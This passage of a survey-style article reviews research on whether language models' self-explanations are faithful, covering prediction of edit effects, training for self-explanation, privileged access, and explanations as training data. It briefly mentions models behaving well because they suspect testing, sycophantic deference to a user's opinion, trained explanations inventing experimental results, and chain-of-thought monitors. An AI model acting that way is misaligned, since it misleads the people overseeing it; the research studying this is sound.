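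The test is somewhat artificial, because anyone who can ask whether an edit would matter could simply make the edit. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the test as a stand-in for questions that no clean experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected that someone was testing it. Activations may represent such a suspicion more clearly than they represent a misread parameter name. The test also barred the predictors from intervening on the model, since that would come close to running the experiment, so the result isn't evidence against patching. And nobody knows how high a score is possible, because some effects may be unpredictable until someone tries them. Even so, we have little reason to trust a tool about causes we can't check if it doesn't help with those we can. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on these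 tools as only suggestive.

### Predicting effects and explaining them

The claims can also serve as training data. After giving a response, the target model receives a claim about it and learns to answer yes or no. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from investigations by Opus. They also trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on about 40,000 claims from its own investigations of itself. Without this second model, it would have been hard to rule out that Qwen3-8B was merely picking up Opus's knowledge. To save money, they measured each rate with 10 responses instead of 30, which made the labels noisier. The 28,000 investigations for the smaller model still cost about $26,000.

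They then tested both models on hints, which the training had not targeted. In one test a user describes a personal conflict and adds an opinion about who was in the wrong. In the other, an exam question comes with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The model has to predict whether its own answer would change without the hint. Each cell below shows how often the predictor answered yes when the hint had mattered, followed by how often it answered yes when the hint had not:

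| Target and hint | Target, untrained | Target, trained | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100%, 100% | 82%, 9% | 67%, 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 99%, 99% | 83%, 53% | 75%, 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0%, 0% | 11%, 0% | 32%, 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 19%, 1% | 45%, 1% | 62%, 3% |

Before training, the small model answered yes to almost everything and the large one to almost nothing. Training helped in all four tests, and Karvonen and colleagues know of no earlier training of this kind that carried over to a task it had left out entirely. But the large model still missed 89% of the cases where a user's opinion had changed its answer, and Opus was more accurate in three of the four tests just from reading the conversations. (On the exam questions Opus had some help. When the hint made no difference, the model's answer was more often correct, so knowing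 the subject was a clue.)

Both trained models also improved on new conversations from CHIVE, including some from PETRI, an automated tool that steers models into risky situations. Their scores there were within 0.03 of Opus's. On the unfiltered claims they did slightly better than Opus, mainly because of claims with vague causes. So the training may have taught them habits of the target that a careful reader wouldn't guess, and the filters remove many of the cases that would reveal this.

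A yes-or-no prediction has limited use because the person asking must already suspect the cause. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to answer "why did you do that?" with the investigator's whole report, which lists causes, supporting experiments and rejected hypotheses. This worked much less well. The large model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had driven its answer rose from 59% to 68%, while Opus scored 64%. The small model named the user's opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where it had mattered and 82% of those where it hadn't. On new conversations, the trained explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific experiments and were often wrong.

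The reports may be part of the cause, because they contain findings that the target model can't access when asked for a reason, such as an error rate of 57% with `upper` and `lower`. Training a model to write such reports may therefore teach it to make up results. Activation oracles similarly learned to guess from training questions whose answers weren't in the activation.

The tests could also be too harsh. An explanation can be right without covering the particular edit that the observer has to judge, and strong observers have less room to improve. When Karvonen and colleagues kept only the cases with a single unmistakable trigger, the trained models mentioned it more often than the untrained ones. They consider this result preliminary because the same pipeline produced the training data and the test.

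### Other ways to reward a faithful explanation

Predicting what influences an answer and mentioning it in an explanation seem to be different skills. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models on each separately in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a word into a question and checked whether the answer changed. In their illustration, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model says that he wants to be helpful. If Jordan *secretly* stays late, the model might answer that he wants to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy.

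Let *I* be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if not, and let *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if not. The reward is

*r* = 1 if *M* = *I*, otherwise 0

Half of the insertions in the data mattered and half didn't, so a model that always mentions the insertion, or never mentions it, earns only half the possible reward.

When Cheah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B only to say whether an inserted word had changed its answer, the correlation between its predictions and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54, but its explanations still didn't mention the words that had changed its answers. Training with the reward also brought the correlation between *M* and *I* to 0.54. Little of this carried over to other kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama's correlation for users' opinions was 0.18, and Qwen3-8B showed no transfer.

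Cheah and colleagues used the original model to label which insertions mattered, and did not update the labels during training. Any training that teaches a model to explain itself also changes the model, so some labels made beforehand go out of date. The researchers concede that part of the gain may come from the model's answers shifting to fit the labels.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that the explanations can keep up anyway. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while penalising changes in that behaviour:

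loss = (loss on explanation labels) + *λ* × (drift of the answers from the original model's)

Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, so the training label is that removing the hint changes the answer. If the model answers B either way by the end of training, the accurate explanation is now that removing the hint doesn't change the answer. In new cases where the old and current behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model favoured the one that fitted its current behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. When *λ* was zero, the answers drifted further from the original model's, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

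Guo and colleagues think the labels have to stay close to what the model currently does, though closeness can't be the only factor. When they replaced some labels with random wrong ones, the effect disappeared unless at least about 70% of the labels agreed with the model's current behaviour. But labels from a Llama model, which matched Qwen's own in only 53% of cases, still worked, although the accuracy of the explanations fell from 88% to 69%. Guo and colleagues also report other evidence that several factors may be involved.

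This means developers might not need fresh labels every time they change a model. But the model may simply be taking a shortcut by answering the question without the hint, which gives an up-to-date answer by definition. That would fit another finding by Guo and colleagues, that patches that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation (a correlation of 0.89). The shortcut isn't available for randomNum, because the model would have to work out how it would usually respond to a script it hasn't been given. When Karvonen and colleagues added a similar penalty while training Qwen3-8B, it preserved the model's behaviour but didn't improve its predictions.

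In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train a target model's chain of thought. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought and predicts how the target model would answer a changed question. If the prediction is wrong, the target model rewrites its reasoning until the simulator predicts correctly, and training then favours the rewritten version.

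One test question came from a woman who had eaten her husband's last doughnut, and it included a cue that the user saw nothing wrong with this. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reasoned that this was a minor matter. After training, it called the act inconsiderate and then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." The experiment supports the claim that the user's opinion changed the answer, but it doesn't show that the model first reached the opposite verdict and then deferred to the user. The rewriting may have taught the model to give that account.

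For cues, Hase and Potts mostly score a monitor that reads the reasoning and has to detect when a cue changed the answer:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

A monitor that flags 81% of the influenced answers and correctly leaves 64% of the others unflagged scores √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72. A monitor that flags nothing scores zero, no matter how rare influenced answers are.

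Training raised scores by 35 points with cues but by only 2 points with more general changes to a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. Karvonen and colleagues cite this contrast as a warning that results with hints may overstate how well a method works elsewhere. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses G-mean and the second uses plain accuracy. Hase and Potts also trained separately for each setting, so the 2 points are the gain from training on the general questions directly, not a measure of how much of the skill with cues carried over. That is, if anything, more discouraging. On two of the four datasets, even that gain came from the target's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasoning. Training also helped little with cues against an answer, raising the G-mean only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34%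 to 72% for cues in favour of one.

Another approach builds the explanations from words already in the text. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) blank out one word at a time and measure how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. This drop is the comprehensiveness of a single word.

The model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative, and the most influential word is "hate". Explanations built from this word come in three styles: naming it, blanking it out, and replacing it to reverse the answer ("I love waking up early"). An explanation passes if making the edit changes the model's answer.

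Even the constructed explanations often fail this test. For the smaller of two models, blanking out the most influential word in short social media posts changed the answer only 34% of the time, compared with 12% for the word the model itself chose. An explanation can fail and still be right, because another word may be enough to produce the same answer, like the second cue for the spam filter. Training on the constructed explanations raised the larger model's pass rate on these posts from 14% to 26% for naming the word and from 30% to 60% for replacing it. Doi and colleagues found that the improvement often carried over from one style to another, which suggests that the models learned more than a format. It carried over reliably to other tasks only for naming words, where the gains were small (4 to 7 points for a model trained on the posts).

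### The dispute over privileged access

None of these results requires a model to know anything about itself that an outsider couldn't learn. Karvonen and colleagues ran the same two-way test as Li and colleagues, training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same set of about 24,000 claims about each target. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

Li and colleagues had found a large advantage with the same pair of models. According to Hase and Potts, the main experiment in an earlier paper, *Looking Inward* by Binder and colleagues (2024), showed that a model could predict its own output better than another model could. But Karvonen and colleagues report that *Looking Inward* found no advantage for predicting the effect of hints. Mayne and colleagues take the predictive value of self-explanations as further evidence of privileged access.

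| Study | What the model predicts or explains | What it competes with | Does it have an advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Effects of varied edits to mostly real prompts | A model trained on the same claims | No |
| Li and colleagues | Its answer without a hint | A model trained on the same labels | Yes |
| Binder and colleagues, main test | Its output for a given prompt | Another model | Yes |
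| Binder and colleagues, hints | The effect of a hint | Another model | No |
| Mayne and colleagues | Its yes-or-no judgements, mostly about people | Explanations by other models that gave the same answer | Yes, a small one |

Mayne and colleagues' result is easier to reconcile with the other results than any other, because the models whose explanations they compared with the target's had not been trained on the target's behaviour. The target's own explanations kept their advantage even when the other model was stronger, so explanations seem to carry information about the model that wrote them. But a model trained on thousands of the target's answers might have had that information too, and Mayne and colleagues didn't test one.

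The conflict between the findings of Li and colleagues and those of Karvonen and colleagues is harder to explain. One difference is that Li and colleagues asked for the new answer, whereas Karvonen and colleagues asked only whether the behaviour would change. This can't fully explain the conflict, because Li and colleagues also scored the yes-or-no part separately, and Qwen still beat Llama at predicting Qwen's behaviour (87.0 against 70.5 on a measure that balances the yes and no cases).

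The shortcut for hints is a more likely reason. It counts as privileged access in the sense that only the model itself can use the information, but it involves no insight into why the model answers as it does. The shortcut is mostly unavailable for CHIVE's claims, so both models have to rely on what the training data taught them about the target. On this account, however, it is puzzling that Binder and colleagues found no advantage with hints. They used different models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such effects may be fragile.

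They also suggest that a model has to learn the target's general habits before it can add anything from its own internal state. Those habits are quick to learn when there is one kind of hint, but 24,000 examples may not be enough when there are thousands of different behaviours. If so, an advantage should appear as the training data grow, which someone could test with more investigations. It is also possible that the trained models have already reached the limit of what is predictable without running the experiment, since they all score about as well as Opus.

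Whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself affects how developers should train models to give explanations. If it has none, they can train a separate explainer and leave the model that people use unchanged, which would keep the labels from going out of date during training.

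## Explanations as training data for a task

Most explanations that developers use as training data explain why an answer is correct, not why a model behaves as it does. Developers train on them to get a model to answer more questions correctly. These explanations are justifications in the sense used earlier, so a good one need not describe how any model works. Developers have tried several criteria for deciding which ones to keep.

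### Explanations written by people

SNLI is a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had 6,325 crowdworkers explain the right answers. One worker explained that "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed" because holding a stick means using one's hands.

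The instructions effectively defined an explanation. Workers had to focus on what wasn't obvious and write something that made sense by itself, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women." If the second sentence followed from the first, they had to justify every part of it that wasn't in the first. Otherwise, one reason was enough. Workers first highlighted the important words. Their explanation had to use at least half of these words and some they hadn't highlighted, because a list of keywords doesn't show how they are connected.

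Many workers still filled in a template, such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]", which fits any pair with the same answer. Camburu and colleagues replaced the 11% of explanations that closely matched a template. By their count, about a tenth of the final explanations were wrong. *NILE* (2020) went further and dropped every explanation that contained either sentence in full, which left about 532,000 for training.

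Overlap with annotators' wording turned out to be a poor measure of an explanation's quality. Camburu and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words and phrases two texts share. One annotator's explanations scored 22.5 against those of two others. A model's explanations scored 22.4, but when the researchers checked a sample in which the model had answered correctly, only 35% of its explanations were correct. People express the same reason in different words, and a wrong explanation can differ from a right one by a single word. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that researchers therefore usually compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

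Training on the explanations didn't improve the model's answers either (83.96% correct, against 84.01% without them). But the explanations were harder than the answers to get right without seeing both sentences. A model given only the second sentence of each pair got 66 answers out of 100 right, because words like "nobody" tend to appear in contradictions. A similar model got only about 7 explanations out of 100 right.

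### Reasoning that ends in the right answer

It is cheaper to have a model write the explanations and to keep those that lead to the right answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, proposed this loop:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. The researchers discard the reasoning if the answer is wrong.
3. For those questions, they show the model the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it.
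4. They train the original model on all the reasoning that reached the right answer, leaving out the hints from step 3, and start again with the trained model.

With this method, a model with 6 billion weights got 72.5% on a test of common sense, compared with 60.0% when trained on the answers alone. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses STaR as a baseline, but notes that this kind of training often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answer is right.

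Wrong reasoning can pass the filter by reaching the right answer by luck. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and guesses on the rest. With five options, it guesses correctly on another 12% of questions, so 12/52, or 23%, of the reasoning that passes is unsound. With two options, the share is 30/70, or 43%. For example, one question in STaR was where a small dog would be barking if a squirrel had run up to its home. The model reasoned, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree."

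A model can reach the right answer by luck even when a question isn't multiple choice. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student who must choose four of six courses, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. There are 3 possible programmes with both mathematics courses, 3 with algebra only and 3 with geometry only, for a total of 9. The model counted the programmes with both courses three times and never counted the others, but still got the correct total.

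Models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that 26% of the correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model came with flawed reasoning, as judged by Claude. To filter these out, the paper uses a second model to score each step. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with 50% expected from discarding at random, but about 18% of the remaining answers would still be flawed. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested stronger models on 32 questions chosen because a weaker model had reached the right answer only through bad reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was flawed in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25.

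### Information beyond the answer

Another criterion is that an explanation should add something to the answer. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each explanation with an empty one that only combines the question and answer into a statement. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the empty explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is

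REV = ln *p*(*y* | *r*, *b*) − ln *p*(*y* | *b*)

where *y* is the answer, *r* the explanation, *b* the empty explanation and *p* the probability that a model trained for the purpose gives to the answer. If the probability is 0.5 with the empty explanation alone and 0.8 with both, REV is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. An explanation that adds nothing scores zero, and one that points to a different answer scores below zero.

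The human-written explanations in e-SNLI scored 0.08, compared with 0.79 for a dataset of common-sense questions. Chen, Brahman and colleagues attribute the low score to the templates. The comparison may also be unfair, because the empty explanation for e-SNLI's sentence pairs already states that one sentence implies or contradicts the other, so any explanation has little to add.

REV measures support for an answer whether or not the answer is right, and it doesn't check facts. Explanations from GPT-3 and from LaMDA, an early Google model, had similar average scores (0.92 and 0.99), although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%. A successor, *RORA* (2024), identifies the parts of an explanation that give the answer away and trains the scoring model to disregard them.

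### The student test

In *Evaluating Explanations: How much do explanations from the teacher aid students?*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) judge explanations by what a learner gains from them. Their example is someone trying to predict a university's admissions decisions by studying past applications and their outcomes. If the committee had also explained each outcome, that person should be able to predict new decisions better, though an explanation such as "We received far too many applications" wouldn't help.

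In the experiments, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, which can be a person or another model. The student receives explanations with its training examples but not with the test cases, so an explanation can't help by revealing the answer it accompanies. If *A* is the share of new cases on which student and teacher agree,

value of the explanations = *A* (trained with them) − *A* (trained without them)

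The explanations were highlighted words in film reviews. One method penalised the student when its attention weights strayed from the highlighted words. Another trained it to predict both the teacher's verdict and which words were highlighted. With people as teachers and 600 training reviews, the first method raised the student's agreement with the teachers from 75.5% to 81.5%. With 1,200 reviews, the gain was only 2.9 points. The student did worse as the researchers replaced more of the highlights with noise.

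They then used a model as the teacher and compared automatic ways of choosing the highlights. These are results for one student, trained with the attention penalty:

| Highlighted words | Agreement, 1,000 reviews | Agreement, 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% |
| Opening words if positive, the next few if negative | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 92.6% |
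| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| Teacher's attention | 93.9% | 95.2% |

The third row is a code for the answer. It would get a perfect score on some tests that supply explanations with the test cases, but here it did harm. LIME ranked first when the researchers scored the same methods on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, yet it did not help this student.

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that the test resists such tricks, but the results for one of their other student models, a simpler network without attention trained on 4,000 reviews, cast doubt on that conclusion. Its agreement with the teacher rose from 71.1% without highlights to 77.4% with the coded highlights, 75.8% with random ones, and 78.1% with the teacher's attention. Most of the gain from the coded highlights seems to have come from having a second task to learn, whatever the task was, so random highlights are a fairer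 baseline than no highlights.

The test also failed to show a benefit for people. Thirty crowdworkers studied 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the teacher's output on 20 reviews without highlights. They were right 75% of the time after seeing random highlights, 69% after seeing highlights based on attention, and 68% after seeing highlights from LIME, but these differences could be due to chance.

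### When explanations can help a learner

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, ask why explanations so often fail to improve a model. They distinguish three uses of explanations: as outputs the model learns to produce, as extra input, and as constraints on what it learns (the attention penalty is an example). They found no earlier work in which producing explanations had improved a model's answers, and they considered extra input the most promising use.

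To study this, they invented a task in which explanations should help. Each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the answer is yes or no. Under one rule, if the list begins with 962 and then 1, the answer is yes when it contains more 80s than 40s. If it begins with 962 and then 2, the numbers to compare are 17 and 27. The explanation gives this rule as (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). There were 500 such rules, with ten training examples of each. A model trained without explanations got about 62% right, and one trained without them on ten times as many examples got 87%. A model that could retrieve the explanations of earlier examples got over 98%.

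Hase and Bansal derive six conditions from variations on this task. The explanation must supply something the model can't easily work out from the input, and it must be relevant to other cases. The input must contain an easily computed clue, like the 962, for finding the explanation. The model must be able to learn how to interpret the explanation. The part that looks up explanations and the part that uses them must each work reasonably well before the other can learn from it.

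A model can fail to interpret an explanation that a person would expect to be easy. Accuracy was over 99% when the explanation included all four numbers, but about 75% when it included only the two that the model had to compare. The model did not distinguish these two numbers, which were added to the end of a list, from the other numbers in the list.

Looking up explanations gave no significant improvement on e-SNLI and two other real datasets. Hase and Bansal can't say which condition failed. For e-SNLI, the first is a likely candidate, since a language model trained on enormous amounts of text would learn little from an explanation that someone holding a stick isn't empty-handed. This would also fit the student test, where the highlights added less as the number of examples grew.

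### Wrong and irrelevant reasoning

When a model writes a chain of thought, the reasoning it learned from also shapes how it reaches new answers, so one would expect correct reasoning to matter more. Chandra and colleagues tested this by training Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on human-written solutions or on reasoning from a larger Gemma model:

| Test | Human-written solutions | Reasoning with wrong answers | Reasoning with right answers |
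|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| Competition mathematics | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| Programming | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | none available | 16% | 36% |

Chandra and colleagues suggest that text from a similar model is easier to learn from, and that reasoning with a wrong answer often contains mostly good steps. Two results support these ideas. Having the larger model reword the human solutions raised the score on competition mathematics from 17% to 20%. And 6 of 10 wrong-answer samples had only minor problems, while 4 of 10 right-answer samples were fundamentally flawed, so the final answer is a poor way to find errors in the reasoning. Those errors do matter, since training the small model entirely on reasoning with invented formulas and false lemmas lowered its score from 12% to 8%.

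Other results fit this. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-weight model scored 53.5% after training on correct-answer reasoning from a weaker model and 50.3% after training on incorrect-answer reasoning. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on 1,000 unfiltered samples led to a score of 50.0% on a mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% after training on only the 421 samples with correct answers. The gap is two problems out of 30, and the larger size of the unfiltered set may explain some of it. But the paper also notes that filtering mostly removes long attempts at hard problems, which are probably the most useful ones to learn from.

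In the most extreme result, models trained on reasoning from the wrong maze solved more mazes than models trained on the right reasoning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find a route through a maze. For the reasoning, they used records of the squares examined by a standard search algorithm, A*. They then shuffled the records, so that each maze kept its correct route but had the reasoning for another maze. On one type of maze, models trained on routes alone solved 10.0%, models trained with the right records solved 79.9%, and models trained with shuffled records solved 83.3%. On another type, models solved 56.2% with the right records and 89.1% with shuffled ones.

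The shuffled records had the right form but no bearing on the maze. Accuracy fell when only a small share of them were shuffled and recovered as the share grew, so Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters more than meaning. The extra text may also help by giving the network more computation before it outputs a route. The model could still learn from the routes, which were always correct, unlike the answers in the experiment with false lemmas.

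A model trained on correct reasoning doesn't necessarily reason correctly. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained a model on artificial school mathematics problems with only valid reasoning. The model's reasoning was invalid for 0.5% of its correct answers on problems with 15 operations, and for 31.6% on problems with 23. Rewarding right answers may not make the reasoning more valid. When Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded them with the second type of maze, the model trained on the right records improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes with valid reasoning fell from 81% to 43%.

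### Teaching value as a criterion

If explanations improve a learner, they contained something it lacked and could use. That makes teaching value a reasonable way to choose training data. Its drawback as a criterion for explanation is that it depends on the learner. A correct explanation of something the learner already knows has no teaching value, and text that helps a model may not help a person. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) cites studies with human participants in which the reasoning that most improved a model's accuracy was not the reasoning that people found most useful.

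An explanation's usefulness as training data is also weak evidence about the model that wrote it. In step 3 of STaR, the model is given the correct answer as a hint when it writes the reasoning, and the training example then omits the hint. By the standards of the hint setting, the explanation is unfaithful by design. Training on such explanations still often improved accuracy.

The student test comes closer to measuring explanation when the teacher is a model, because the student has to match the teacher's mistakes as well as its correct answers. But that teacher was right on 93.5% of the reviews, so explanations could help just by teaching the task, as in the prediction tests, unless the test includes many of the teacher's mistakes.

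Another useful check is to shuffle the explanations between cases. If the student learns just as much from the shuffled set, as happened with the mazes, the gain can't come from the information each explanation gives about its own case.
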